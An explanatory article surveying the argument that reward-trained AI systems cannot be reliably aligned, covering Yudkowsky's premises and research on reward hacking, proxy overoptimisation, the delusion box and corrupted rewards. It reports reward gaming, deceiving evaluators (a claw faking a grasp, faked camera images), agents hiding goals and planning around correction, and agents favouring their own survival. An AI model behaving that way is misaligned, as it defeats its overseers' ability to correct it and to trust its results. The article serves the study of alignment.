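# Can reinforcement-learning systems trained on enormous data be reliably aligned? The case that they cannot, and the replies

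## What is being claimed, and how does reinforcement learning work?

Reinforcement learning (RL) trains a computer system by trial and error. The system acts and receives a numerical score (the reward), and training then makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. RL has produced programs that play Go and chess better than any human, and chatbot companies use it to turn a program that predicts text into an assistant that carries out requests. AI alignment is the problem of getting such systems to pursue the goals their designers intend.

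One argument in alignment theory holds that no known method makes an agent trained by reward reliably adopt the intended goals, and that the gap between intended and actual goals grows more dangerous as the agent grows more capable. Eliezer Yudkowsky (2022) gave the best-known statement of this argument in *AGI ruin*, which he posted on the forum LessWrong on 5 June 2022. It lists reasons to expect artificial general intelligence (AGI, a system that matches or beats people across a wide range of intellectual work) to kill everyone.

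### The training loop

A robot vacuum cleaner with a camera can illustrate reinforcement learning. At each step it receives an observation, the current camera image. Its policy is the rule that turns observations into behaviour, in practice a neural network. The policy picks an action, either vacuuming here or driving on. A small program then compares the images from before and after the action and gives a reward of 1 if crumbs have disappeared and 0 otherwise.

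Training then updates the policy. Suppose a single adjustable number θ sets the probability p that the robot vacuums when it sees crumbs, through p = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)). Before training, θ = 0 and p = 0.5. One of the simplest learning rules adds η × reward × (1 − p) to θ whenever the robot has vacuumed, where η is a step size. With η = 0.4 and a reward of 1, one rewarded try moves θ to 0.2 and p to 0.55, and a second moves p to 0.59. If the robot drives on instead, the reward is 0 and θ doesn't change. A large network may have billions of adjustable numbers instead of one, but the reward still sets the size and direction of the change. In this rule, the robot never receives the reward as an instruction or a description of the task.

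An agent must often give up a small reward now for a larger one later, so RL methods aim to maximize a sum of rewards over time, r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, shrinks later rewards. In an example from Murphy's *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), where γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 is worth 0.86 if the agent needs 15 steps to reach it and 0.84 if it needs 17. The optimal policy is the one with the highest expected sum. This definition takes the reward as given, but someone has to write it.

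Murphy separates the state of the world (here, the floor) from the observation that reaches the agent (the camera image), which may be partial and noisy. A robot in a maze sees only what is in front of it, and an image of a door may match many places that each call for a different action. When the observation reveals the whole state, as in chess, the problem is called a Markov decision process (MDP), and the theory is fairly simple. Otherwise, the ideal agent keeps updating a probability for every possible state of the world, based on everything it has seen and done. Computing these probabilities exactly is infeasible for most real problems, so working agents use approximations, such as a network with a memory.

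The reward may also be based on incomplete information, and giving the agent better information does not fix that. If the robot pushes the crumbs under a rug, the second image shows a clean floor and the program outputs a reward of 1. The crumbs' actual location is a latent variable, a fact that can only be inferred from observations. The robot may infer it correctly, but the program still computes the reward from the images alone. Designers often have little choice about this. In the MineDojo project, Murphy reports, researchers who wanted to train agents in the video game Minecraft trained a reward model that scores the last few frames of video against a goal, such as shearing a sheep for wool.

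RL methods also differ in whether the agent learns to predict the world. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) defines model-free RL as finding good actions directly from interaction, without a separate model of the environment. The robot above is model-free. A model-based agent learns how the world responds to its actions and which outcomes bring reward, and plans with those predictions. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) illustrates this with an agent named PlaNet, which generates many possible action sequences, predicts where each would lead, and adds up the reward it expects along the way. PlaNet learns to estimate these rewards, and its estimates can be wrong for plans unlike anything it has tried.

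It is natural to say that PlaNet "wants" whatever its reward model scores highly, but the word needs a definition for a model-free network. Ngo and colleagues say that a policy has a goal if it consistently selects behaviour by predicting whether that behaviour will lead to some favoured set of outcomes. This definition does not imply that the policy has feelings. Ngo and colleagues call it an open question how far model-free networks plan in this sense inside their weights, though they cite experiments in which planning seems to have emerged without anyone building it in.

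### Two kinds of system

An RL system trained on enormous data may have generated the data itself, or most of the data may have come from people. The argument applies differently in each case.

In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, RL pioneers Silver and Sutton (2025) predict that the strongest future agents will learn mainly by acting and observing what happens. They argue that human text is running out as a source of improvement and cannot contain discoveries that nobody has made. One of their examples is AlphaProof, a mathematics program that began with about a hundred thousand formal proofs by human mathematicians and then generated a hundred million more by working with a formal proof system. They would also like rewards to come from measurable events. If a user asks to get fitter, the system might compute a reward from heart rate, sleep and steps taken. Sutton has since cofounded a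 company, Oak Lab, to build agents that learn continuously from their own experience, according to Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*.

Most of a large language model's training data comes from people. Developers first pretrain the model to predict very large amounts of text, then apply RL. In the set-up that Ngo and colleagues analyse, people judge the model's answers, developers fit a reward function to those judgments, and RL trains the model to score highly on that function. Developers have since added rewards for results that a program can check, such as whether code passes its tests.

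Steven Byrnes, who works on the alignment of model-based RL agents, argues in *Foom & Doom 2* (2025) that when a language model does something competent, it is almost entirely because people would write something similar in similar circumstances, whereas an experience-driven agent's competence comes from its history of reward. A model trained on human text picks up human habits, including ordinary decency, but an agent that learns from reward alone starts with none of them. Byrnes counts the apparent niceness of the language models of the time as real evidence about those models, but he warns that his account of them might stop being true as developers apply more RL.

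So the argument is strongest against the experience-driven agent. Applying it to the language model also requires showing that further RL overrides what the model learned in pretraining, or that what it learned was never good enough.

### The argument in four premises

Yudkowsky wrote a list and not a proof. Put in order, the argument runs:

1. A reward does not fully express what people want.
2. A reward computed from observations does not identify the state of the world behind those observations.
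3. Training on a reward does not fix what the agent wants.
4. The errors that result become more dangerous as the agent's power level grows, that is, as its abilities and the options open to it increase.

Therefore no known method reliably aligns such systems in general.

Premise 2 comes from Yudkowsky's points 18 and 19, premise 3 from his points 16 and 17, and premise 4 from his points 10 to 15. The worry in premise 1 is much older than his list. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026) traces it at least to the mathematician Norbert Wiener in 1960.

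The first three premises describe different faults, each of which can occur alone. In the boat-racing game Coast Runners, an RL agent earned points by spinning in circles when its designers wanted it to follow the course. Byrnes uses this example in *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2025), his reply to Silver and Sutton. Points were a poor stand-in for racing, which is the fault described in premise 1. No misleading picture was involved, because the game's software tracked the score exactly.

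By comparison, Ngo and colleagues describe an experiment in which people wanted a robot claw to grab a ball. That goal was easy to state, but the trainers judged success from a camera view, and the policy learned to hold the claw between the camera and the ball so that it looked like a grasp. The example illustrates premise 2 without depending on premise 1.

In a third case from the same paper, the reward was right and the software computed it correctly. Agents received reward for opening boxes, each of which used up one key. During training there were more boxes than keys, so collecting every key always helped them get more reward. In the tests there were more keys than boxes, and the agents still competently collected keys they had no use for. This case illustrates premise 3, and no correction to the reward would have revealed the problem during training.

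The faults can also offset one another. Under premises 1 and 2, the reward is a bad target, and under premise 3, training may miss it, which is sometimes fortunate. Yudkowsky grants that a system could come to care about real things in the world by accident, as humans partly have, but he denies that anyone knows how to bring this about on purpose.

None of these failures hurt anyone. A programmer who sees a boat spinning in circles can switch it off, change the reward or the course, and train again. Byrnes calls this the usual agent debugging loop. Premise 4 implies that the loop eventually stops working. Byrnes argues that a good enough planner would treat the programmer's intervention as another obstacle and plan around it, for instance by hiding its goal.

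Two further ideas support this, and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Yudkowsky works, states them at the start of its own edition of the list. Orthogonality is the thesis that high intelligence can in principle serve almost any goal. Instrumental convergence is the thesis that very different goals give an agent the same reasons to gain control of resources and to hide its aims while it is weak. The other three premises may all be true and amount only to a nuisance if premise 4 is false, but if it is true, any one of them is enough to cause serious trouble, and improving the reward answers only part of the argument.

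The premises concern rewards, so the argument needs a further step to reach a conclusion about every known method. Yudkowsky supplies it by asserting that current techniques shape a system only through outward behaviour that someone can score, and that they give no general way to put a particular goal inside the system or to verify that the goal is there. A single general method that worked would refute this assertion.

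### How much the claim covers

A method aligns systems *reliably* if its users have good grounds, before they run a system, to expect acceptable behaviour in situations that training did not cover. A clean test record does not by itself provide such grounds. *In general* means across an open range of tasks and systems, so one well-behaved program is not a counterexample. A method works *at every power level* if it keeps working as the system gains abilities and options, including at levels where safe testing was impossible.

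A person can deny that anyone has such a method and still think well of the systems now in use. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, an essay adapted from a document for staff at the AI company Anthropic, nevertheless describes most current language models as "pretty well aligned".

Großmann defends a stronger position, that even with a fixed target, it is generally infeasible to reliably build or certify a system that meets the target across open-ended conditions of use. Part of his case rests on computational results. One is that no procedure can decide, for every sufficiently expressive system, whether it has a given non-trivial alignment property on all inputs. He grants that these are worst-case results, and they leave room for engineers to build a particular system that they can check. He also accepts that people can achieve narrow, well-specified objectives under restricted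 conditions.

Yudkowsky's claim is weaker than an impossibility theorem. In the preamble to *AGI Ruin*, he says that nothing on his list is impossible in principle. If we had a textbook from a hundred years in the future, containing the simple ideas that turn out to work, he thinks people could probably build an aligned superintelligence in six months. He compares this to neural network engineering, where most networks used complicated and fragile sigmoid activations for decades before researchers adopted the function max(x, 0), which is far simpler and works much better. Alignment may have a similarly simple solution, but nobody has found it, and he expects developers to face the first lethally dangerous system without it. He would expect ordinary science to succeed with a century and unlimited retries, and most of the danger in his account comes from having only one try at the level where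 failure kills everybody.

Yudkowsky also sets a low bar for success. He would be satisfied with a powerful AGI that had a less than even chance of killing more than a billion people, and he writes that "if there are any survivors, you solved alignment". He does not ask for proof, certainty, or a machine with exactly human values. Premise 1 therefore matters much less to his claim, because the reward no longer has to capture everything people care about. Großmann's observation that human values conflict and shift over time also has little bearing on it, since people who disagree about nearly everything else can still agree on survival.

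The bar is high in one respect, however, because the system must be strong enough for what he calls a pivotal act, one that stops everyone else from building an unaligned AGI. His stock example, which he says he does not advocate, is burning all the world's GPUs, the chips that AI runs on. A harmless weak system leaves the next developer free to build a dangerous one, so a polite assistant that never harms anyone does not count as success in this sense, however long its good record. Someone who thinks that laws, or many weaker systems together, could keep a dangerous AGI from appearing has reason to accept alignment that holds only up to a moderate level of power. The conclusion then matters much less to that person, even if all four premises are true.

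## Can a reward be specified that captures what people want?

Premise 1, that a reward does not fully express what people want, is easiest to test when the program that gives the reward has complete information. Suppose the robot vacuum cleaner's reward program can detect the whole state of the house, including crumbs under the rug. Then the only question left is what it should reward.

In principle, a reward that captures what people want always exists. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe et al., 2022) cites a proof that any behaviour is optimal under some reward function. For example, the agent could get a reward of 1 whenever it does the right thing and 0 otherwise. But whoever writes that reward must already know the right thing to do in every state, which is what RL was supposed to find out. Designers therefore use a proxy reward that is easier to write down or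 measure, and hope that raising it also raises what they care about.

### When a better score makes things worse

Skalse and colleagues define when increasing a proxy reward can reduce the true reward. Let J₁(π) be the expected total reward of a policy π under the true reward, and J₂(π) its expected total under the proxy. The two rewards are *hackable* if there are policies π and π′ such that J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′), so that switching from π′ to π raises the proxy reward but lowers the true one. If no such policies exist, the rewards are *unhackable*, and increasing the proxy reward never lowers the true reward.

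In their example, a robot cleans a house with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, and the owner values each clean room at 1. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because cleaning the attic scores 1 and cleaning the other two rooms scores 0, although the owner would rather have those two rooms clean. A proxy that rewards the attic and the bedroom but not the kitchen is unhackable, because any choice of rooms with a higher score is worth at least as much to the owner.

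A proxy can also ignore differences in importance. Suppose the owner values a clean attic at 1, a clean bedroom at 1.5 and a clean kitchen at 2, and the proxy counts clean rooms. This proxy is unhackable. But if the kitchen is worth 3, the proxy becomes hackable, because it scores cleaning the attic and bedroom (worth 2.5) above cleaning only the kitchen. It is hard to tell by looking which simplifications are safe.

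These robots either clean a room or leave it, but RL policies usually give each action a probability. With such policies, even the safe proxy, which leaves out the kitchen, can give a higher score to a robot that is worth less to the owner. One robot cleans the attic 60% of the time and does nothing else, so it scores 0.6 and is worth 0.6. Another cleans the attic 50% of the time and always cleans the kitchen, so it scores only 0.5 but is worth 1.5.

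Skalse and colleagues prove that, over the set of all stochastic policies (those that may choose actions at random), two rewards are unhackable only if they rank all policies in the same order or one of them gives every policy the same value.

The proof relies on a policy's expected total reward being a weighted sum, J(π) = Σ R(s,a) F(s,a). Here R(s,a) is the reward for taking action a in state s, and F(s,a) is how often the policy is expected to do so, with later visits discounted. Each policy is therefore a point in a space with one axis for each state-action pair, and each reward is a direction in that space. A policy's value is how far its point lies along that direction. Stochastic policies fill a solid region of the space. If the proxy and the true reward point in even slightly different directions, then from any point inside the region, some short step increases the policy's value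 under the proxy and decreases its value under the true reward.

This is a problem for designers who want to reward a narrow task without specifying everything people value. The narrow reward is a proxy for those broader values, so the two are hackable.

However, the theorem is a worst-case result. It guarantees that some improvement in the proxy reward is harmful, but the harm may be tiny, and training may never find that improvement. Skalse and colleagues concede that their definition is arguably too strict. A dishwashing reward would count as hackable because a policy could neglect the dishes and solve climate change, though an agent learning to wash dishes is unlikely to find that policy. They also report that Pan and colleagues wrote proxy rewards for nine settings and saw reward hacking in five. The theorem covers harms as different as cleaning the wrong room and killing everyone, so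 it doesn't show that a proxy would fail Yudkowsky's low bar.

Restricting the set of policies can change the result, but some natural restrictions don't help. The theorem still applies when the set includes only policies that score well on the proxy, which training tends to produce, or only policies that almost always take the same action in a given state, because the remaining policies still fill a small solid region.

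If the choice is instead limited to a finite list of policies, and at least two of them behave differently, every reward has an unhackable counterpart that is neither constant nor a copy of its ranking. But designers cannot freely choose which policies to treat as equally good. A world with two states and two actions has four policies that never randomise, which form six pairs. Skalse and colleagues found that, for any strict ranking of the four that a reward can express, only one of the six pairs can be tied without making the reward constant. They recommend using a learned reward only to produce a policy in a controlled setting, and validating that policy before deploying it.

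### Leaving out things people value

In the cleaning example, cleaning the attic does not make the kitchen dirtier. But *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) studies a world in which improving one thing eventually comes at the expense of another. The world has L attributes, and a person is better off with more of any of them, but the agent's reward depends on only some of them. Resources are limited, so the attributes cannot all keep increasing, and each has a floor below which it cannot fall.

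They illustrate this with a system that recommends content on a website. The designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community, and total utility is the sum of the four. Users' attention is limited, which the model represents by requiring the squares of the four attributes to add up to no more than 100. Well-being is very hard to measure, so the reward includes only revenue and quality.

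Take a site that starts with 2 units each of revenue and quality and 6 units each of diversity and well-being, for a total of 16. The squares add up to 80, which is below the limit of 100, so the agent can raise revenue and quality to about 3.7 each without reducing the other two. This brings the total to 19.5, close to the maximum of 20. After that, the agent can raise revenue and quality further only by reducing diversity and well-being. It ends with about 7.1 each of revenue and quality and none of the other two, for a total of 14.1, which is lower than the total it started with.

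As long as any omitted attribute is above its minimum, the agent can lower it a little and put the freed resources toward something it gets rewarded for. So if the process settles, every omitted attribute will be at its minimum.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove when this becomes disastrous. Their main condition is that any large enough change to the world, in any direction, leads to a state that is either impossible or undesirable. Diminishing returns can produce this, since each further unit of an attribute is then worth less compared with the resources it uses. If the condition holds and an omitted attribute can fall low enough, optimising a fixed reward eventually pushes utility below any given level. This is true whichever attributes the reward includes and whichever algorithm the agent uses.

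In the website example, the loss stops at 14.1 because pushing diversity below zero would free no attention. The theorem's unlimited loss requires an attribute that can fall very far, an agent able to push it there, and a reward that nobody changes. The resource assumption fits a very powerful agent better than a weak one. A recommender system competes with people for little more than their attention, whereas an agent that could rebuild much of the world would have uses for the land and energy that people depend on.

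### Learning the reward from people's judgments

Nobody can list everything people value, so developers of language models fit a reward model to people's judgments instead. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured what happens when a language model is trained too heavily to score well on such a reward model. Human judgments were too expensive for the number of measurements they needed, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) and treated its scores as the truth. The gold model picked the better answer in 100,000 pairs, and the researchers trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90% of these choices.

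They then optimised a GPT-3 model's answers against each proxy, separately with RL and with best-of-n sampling, which generates n answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. With both methods, the proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose to a peak and then fell.

They measured the amount of optimisation by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which grows as the model's probabilities for its answers move away from where they started. With d as the square root of this divergence, the gain in gold reward closely followed these formulas:

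- best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)
- RL: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

The constant α describes how quickly the gold score climbs at first, and β how strongly errors in the proxy pull it down. For best-of-n, the gain peaks at d = α/2β and falls to zero at twice that distance. For RL, it falls to zero at about 2.7 times the peak distance. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000.

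Independent, normally distributed noise in the proxy cannot explain the fall by itself. Suppose the proxy score is the gold score plus such noise, and the gold score is also normally distributed, with the same variance as the noise. An answer that scores one point higher on the proxy is then, on average, half a point better on the gold score, so selecting for the proxy still improves the answers. The proxies must therefore have had other kinds of error. For example, the noise may not have been normal, or the proxies may have misjudged unusual answers.

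Larger proxies and more data gave better results, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons barely beat chance. One result goes against the idea that more capable systems exploit a flawed reward more. Policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters reached their highest gold scores at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was almost the same for both. But Gao and colleagues compared only these two sizes, and both models were far weaker than current ones.

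Some methods skip the reward model and train the language model directly on people's comparisons. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that Gao and colleagues' RL formula for over-optimisation also fits these methods, with GPT-4's judgements used as the ground truth. Models trained this way learn to write longer answers, but a correction for length did not stop the over-optimisation and may have made it worse.

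Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the experiment with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and up to 300,000 comparisons to find out how much improvement a given amount of data can support. In their theory, the possible gain grows in proportion to √min(log M, K), where M is the number of comparisons and K is a limit on how far the policy may move from its starting point, measured by KL divergence. Raising K far above log M brings no benefit and risks over-optimisation. In the experiments, the highest gold score grew roughly with √log M, as predicted.

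This is very slow growth. Ignoring constants, doubling the gain that a thousand comparisons can support would take a trillion. The theory assumes that the quality of answers follows a normal distribution, and Aouad and colleagues have yet to test it on human judgments or on policies trained with RL. (They selected or reweighted answers from a fixed model.)

The experiments with gold models measure how well a reward model can copy a judge that is right by definition. They leave out any difference between what people approve of and what is good for them. Within that limit, they show that a flawed reward can be useful, because on every curve that rises before it falls, optimising the proxy improves the answers up to the peak.

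### Mistaking means for ends

Collecting more judgments does not help if developers misunderstand what they mean. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, imagine an assistant that sees Alice choose vegetables over ice cream. She may like vegetables better, or she may dislike them and eat them for her health. If health is the reason, the assistant should look for healthier ice cream rather than serve her more vegetables.

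In their terms, a state's *reward* is how good it is in itself, and its *value* also counts the rewards it is likely to lead to. Their main example has three states. The common state has a reward of 0, the instrumental state (a means to an end) has a reward of −1, and the terminal state (the end itself) has a large reward M. At each step, an agent that tries to leave the common state has a small probability ε of reaching the instrumental state. There it can stay or move on to the terminal state, from which it returns to the common state.

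Let M = 20 and ε = 0.01. The best an agent can do is always move on, which takes about 102 steps for a full round and earns 20 − 1 = 19, or about 0.19 per step. Now suppose the designers mistakenly give the instrumental state a reward of +1, because people seem to like being there. A full round now scores 21, or about 0.21 per step, but staying in the instrumental state scores 1 per step. The agent that maximises this reward stays there forever and earns a true reward of −1 per step, the worst possible result.

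Marklund and colleagues prove that in this example any fixed degree of confusion between reward and value leads to the worst result if M is large enough and ε small enough. They also show how a common method of reward learning can produce this confusion. People watch two short clips of behaviour and say which they prefer, and the method assumes that they compare only the rewards within the clips. If people also consider where each clip is leading, the method attributes the expected future benefit to the states themselves. When each clip is a single step, the learned reward equals the value function plus a constant, even with unlimited data.

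The proof that slight confusion is disastrous covers only this three-state world. Marklund and colleagues expect similar trouble where the best states are hard to return to and the agent can linger in a useful but unpleasant state. They leave a general theorem to future work and admit that their definition of confusion is probably too narrow for real settings. A reward model that represented people's beliefs about the future separately from their goals would in principle avoid this error, but it would have to separate the two very accurately.

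### Letting users adjust the reward

Silver and Sutton propose a reward that keeps changing. It would combine many measurable signals, and feedback from the user would determine how much each signal counts. If the fitness assistant raised a user's step count but reduced their sleep, the user could complain and the system would give sleep more weight. Silver and Sutton hope to build an AI that users can steer towards whatever behaviour they want.

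Byrnes finds the proposal vague and reconstructs it as one RL system inside another. In his version, the user presses a "good" or "bad" button, and the inner system learns from these presses how to weight a hundred measurements, such as the user's body mass index, a company's profits and the number of likes on Facebook. The outer system acts in the world to maximise the result.

Byrnes objects that every possible setting of the weights produces a dangerous agent, so it doesn't matter how cleverly the inner system chooses among them. A powerful agent that cared only about someone's fitness measurements would prefer to force that person to exercise forever under threat of death. If the programmers rule out this plan, the agent has reason to look for the nearest plan they forgot to rule out. Rewarding only the next hour's progress would remove the motive for such schemes, but it would also remove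 the long-term planning that Silver and Sutton see as a main attraction of experience-driven agents.

Byrnes argues from examples and doesn't prove that every setting is bad. Some people are both highly capable and kind, and he takes this as evidence that some combination of reward function and training environment would produce an AI with both qualities. He thinks the human brain has its own reward function, part of which makes kindness feel good in itself, but that nobody understands that part well enough to copy it.

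Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give some theoretical support for adjustable rewards. In their model, a person who can replace the reward at regular intervals can keep gaining. At each interval, the person rewards the attributes that currently add the most value for the resources they use, then changes the reward before the agent has taken too many resources from the other attributes.

This works only under several conditions. The person must know which attributes matter most at the moment. The agent must not damage an omitted attribute unless doing so helps it increase a rewarded one. (If the agent might do damage for no gain, the only safe choice is to switch it off immediately.) The agent must also change the world slowly enough for the person to react, and it must not interfere when the person changes the reward.

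Silver and Sutton's plan needs something like the last two conditions, and Byrnes expects a sufficiently capable planner to violate them. Both sides can accept that feedback improves the reward of an agent that permits correction. They disagree about whether a much more capable agent would still permit correction, which is the subject of premise 4.

### How small an error can be disastrous?

*Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) examines whether a reward that was almost right would be good enough. It assumes that training works unusually well, guaranteeing that the agent's values closely match human values, and that the agent then optimises the world with ever greater power. The paper calls the agent's values catastrophic if this optimisation drives human value down to its lowest possible level.

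In one example, an agent controls two railway switches. People value the outcome at 0.9 if both trains go straight, at 0.7 or 0.4 if only one turns, and at 0 if both turn, because then they crash. The agent agrees about the first three outcomes but values the crash at 1, so with enough power it will cause the crash. If people regard no outcome as perfect, such an agent can pass a test that tolerates even one wrong value. Ten switches have 1,024 possible settings, so an agent could agree with people on 99.9% of them and still be catastrophic.

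When the possible states of the world form a continuum, catastrophic values can pass any test of this kind, however strict. Cross and colleagues construct such values by adding a very thin spike to the human values at the worst state. Random checks would almost never hit the spike, but an optimiser that searches everywhere will end up there.

Cross and colleagues also respond to Neth, who, according to them, criticized Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model for considering only rewards that leave attributes out, when a reward could include every attribute and still be simpler than human values. They show that including every attribute is not sufficient. A restaurant agent may be rewarded for both the number of meals and customer satisfaction, the two things its owners value, but with different weights from theirs. For some weightings, the plan that earns the most reward is to serve as many meals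 as possible and ignore satisfaction completely.

These results show that catastrophic values can pass the test. Cross and colleagues do not estimate how often training would produce such values, and they describe their spike as unnatural. They expect the most natural candidates to be well aligned if the test is strict enough. But passing the test gives good grounds for trusting a system only if there is also reason to think that training rarely produces catastrophic values that can pass it.

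*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) comes closer to a claim about likelihood. It proves that, under certain conditions, pursuing a fixed goal about outcomes leads to catastrophe once the agent is capable enough. Aouad and colleagues, who use a similar model, describe the result as catastrophe with high probability. Simple or random behaviour is safe under the same conditions, so the danger comes from the agent's capability.

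In the railway example, the damage done by the agent's wrong values depends heavily on how strongly it optimises. One of the optimisers that Cross and colleagues consider starts with a probability for each outcome and multiplies it by e^(kg), where g is the agent's value for that outcome and k is its optimising power. It then rescales the results to add up to 1. If the four outcomes start out equally likely, the expected human value is 0.50 at k = 0 and 0.49 at k = 1, so weak optimisation does little damage. With the agent's values unchanged, the expected human value drops to 0.26 at k = 10, and by k = 100 a crash is practically certain.

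Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy conclude that limiting an agent's capabilities by the right amount both prevents catastrophe and produces valuable outcomes. The right amount is hard to know. Gao and colleagues could see where the gold score peaked because they could compute it at every stage of optimisation. A developer who has only the proxy score sees it keep rising after the gold score has peaked.

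## Why does a reward based on observations fail to identify the state of the world?

Suppose the designers know exactly what they want, which is for a diamond to stay in its vault, so premise 1 causes no trouble. The program that gives the reward still has no direct access to the diamond. It receives camera images, and premise 2 holds that no calculation on those images can substitute for access to the diamond itself.

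Premise 2 combines two of Yudkowsky's points. Point 18, in MIRI's edition of the list, concerns rewards that people give. An agent can get such a reward by doing what the people want, or by deceiving them, corrupting them, or replacing them with something else that sends the signal. The signal is the same in every case, so it is not reliable evidence that the agent did the right thing. Point 19 extends this to all rewards and sensors. Yudkowsky says nobody knows how to use rewards or sense data to aim a system at particular things in the environment, rather than at fairly shallow functions of the data. For example, he says nobody knows of a function of a webcam's images that gives a high reward only when the people outside the camera's view are safe.

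He calls this a fact about the environment, not any particular agent. Dangerous worlds that produce the right picture exist whether or not anyone looks for them, and a more capable agent is better at finding them. In point 20 he adds that human raters make predictable errors, so a model that predicts their ratings perfectly will also predict high scores for whatever exploits those errors.

### Two states, one image

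Let O(s) be the observation that a state s of the world produces, and let the reward be R(s) = f(O(s)) for some function f. If two states s and s′ produce the same observation, then R(s) = f(O(s)) = f(O(s′)) = R(s′). This holds for every f, including a neural network trained on unlimited data, so if the designers prefer s to s′, no f can give s a higher reward. The same argument applies when the reward is based on a whole recording instead of one image, because two histories that produce the same recording must receive the same score.

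Whether the agent will bring about the worse state depends on how easily it can do so. Suppose a camera watches the diamond, and the reward is 1 if the image shows a diamond and 0 otherwise. If the agent guards the diamond, the diamond survives 90% of the time, and the image shows a diamond in exactly those cases. If the agent instead fakes the image, perhaps by putting a photograph in front of the lens, the diamond survives only 10% of the time. Guarding earns an average reward of 0.9, while faking earns q, the probability that the faked image shows a diamond.

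A clumsy agent with q = 0.3 earns three times as much by guarding the diamond as by faking, so training strengthens the behaviour that the owner wants. With the same camera and reward program, a skilled agent with q = 0.99 earns more by faking. Once q passes 0.9, the best-scoring policy switches from guarding to faking, and the diamond's chance of survival drops from 90% to 10%. The best available reward rises gradually from 0.9 towards 0.99, so an owner who watches only the reward sees a small improvement.

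Everitt and Hutter (2018), in *The Alignment Problem for Bayesian History-Based Reinforcement Learners*, define misalignment as the difference between the agent's utility, which depends on what it does and observes, and the designer's utility, which depends on the state of the world. They average this difference over the histories that the agent's own behaviour produces. In this example, the two utilities agree while the agent guards but usually disagree once it fakes. By this definition, the same reward can be well aligned for one agent and badly misaligned for another.

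Designers can also let the reward depend on a record of the agent's actions. Two histories with the same images can then receive different scores if the actions differ. For example, a record of a robot arm holding up a photograph of the diamond would distinguish faking its presence from guarding it. But such a record consists of motor commands or lines of code, and someone still has to work out what they did to the diamond. For a long or unfamiliar plan, that may be as hard as the original problem.

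### The delusion box

In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, Ring and Orseau consider an agent that can control everything that reaches its senses through a mechanism they call a delusion box. The environment's output passes through a function d before it reaches the agent, and the agent writes the program for d as part of each action. At the start, d changes nothing.

The agents in this analysis have unlimited computing power. An RL agent can program the box to output the maximum reward of 1 at every step. Let P be the probability the agent assigns to the box's existence, and r̄ the average reward it expects without using the box. Using the box has an expected value above P. Leaving it alone has an expected value below P·r̄ + (1 − P), which assumes full reward if there is no box. So the agent starts using the box, at the latest, when P exceeds 1/(2 − r̄). This threshold is two-thirds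 if r̄ is 0.5, and about 91% if r̄ is 0.9.

Taking away the reward signal does not solve the problem. Ring and Orseau also consider an agent whose built-in goal is met when its observations match a certain pattern. That agent also uses the box if it can produce the pattern sooner there than in the world. An agent that wants to predict its inputs correctly will feed itself a predictable sequence. Of their four agents, only the one that seeks knowledge avoids constant use of the box, because it learns little about the outside world from a signal it wrote itself. But it cares about its environment only as something to learn about, so it would be a poor guard for a diamond. *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* recommends computing utility from the agent's model of the world instead of from its inputs, which requires an accurate model.

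An agent absorbed in its own reward signal may still have a reason to protect itself. Ring and Orseau consider an environment that can rewrite the agent's program. The delusion box guarantees full reward as long as the program stays intact, so the agent only has to plan to keep it intact. In a simplified case, they argue that the optimal RL agent behaves exactly like an agent whose only aim is to survive.

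### Learning from a corrupted reward

An agent might instead treat its reward as evidence of what the designers want, and avoid rewards that look false. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) examines how well this can work. In its model, each state has a true reward between 0 and 1, and a corruption function converts it into the reward the agent observes. In one example, a house robot discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor and gives it the maximum reward.

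"Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel" measures failure by regret, which is how much less true reward an agent collects than it could have if it had known the world from the start. The paper's no-free-lunch theorem shows that if any true reward and any corruption are possible, every agent's worst-case regret is at least half that of the worst possible agent.

The proof pairs each world with a mirror world, where a true reward of x becomes 1 − x and the corruption function changes to keep the observed rewards the same. The agent receives identical data in both worlds and therefore behaves identically. Its true rewards in the two worlds add up to 1 at every step, so the better it does in one world, the worse it does in the other. If the robot leaves the shower to bake cakes, it may be in the world where the reward for cakes is false and the reward for showering is genuine.

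Everitt and colleagues do not find this surprising, since allowing every possible corruption leaves no connection between observed and true reward. They therefore make the problem much easier by assuming that only a few states can be corrupt, that high rewards are common, and that the agent can reach any state and stay there. Even so, they construct a set of possible worlds, with at most two corrupt states in each, where an ordinary RL agent and an agent that tries to maximise the true reward both do almost as badly as possible. With ten risky states, each agent's worst-case loss is 0.9 per step in the long run.

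The second agent has the right aim but inadequate data. After exploring, it settles on the state that seems best given its beliefs. But another possible world would produce the same observations, and in that world this state has the lowest true reward and a different state has the highest.

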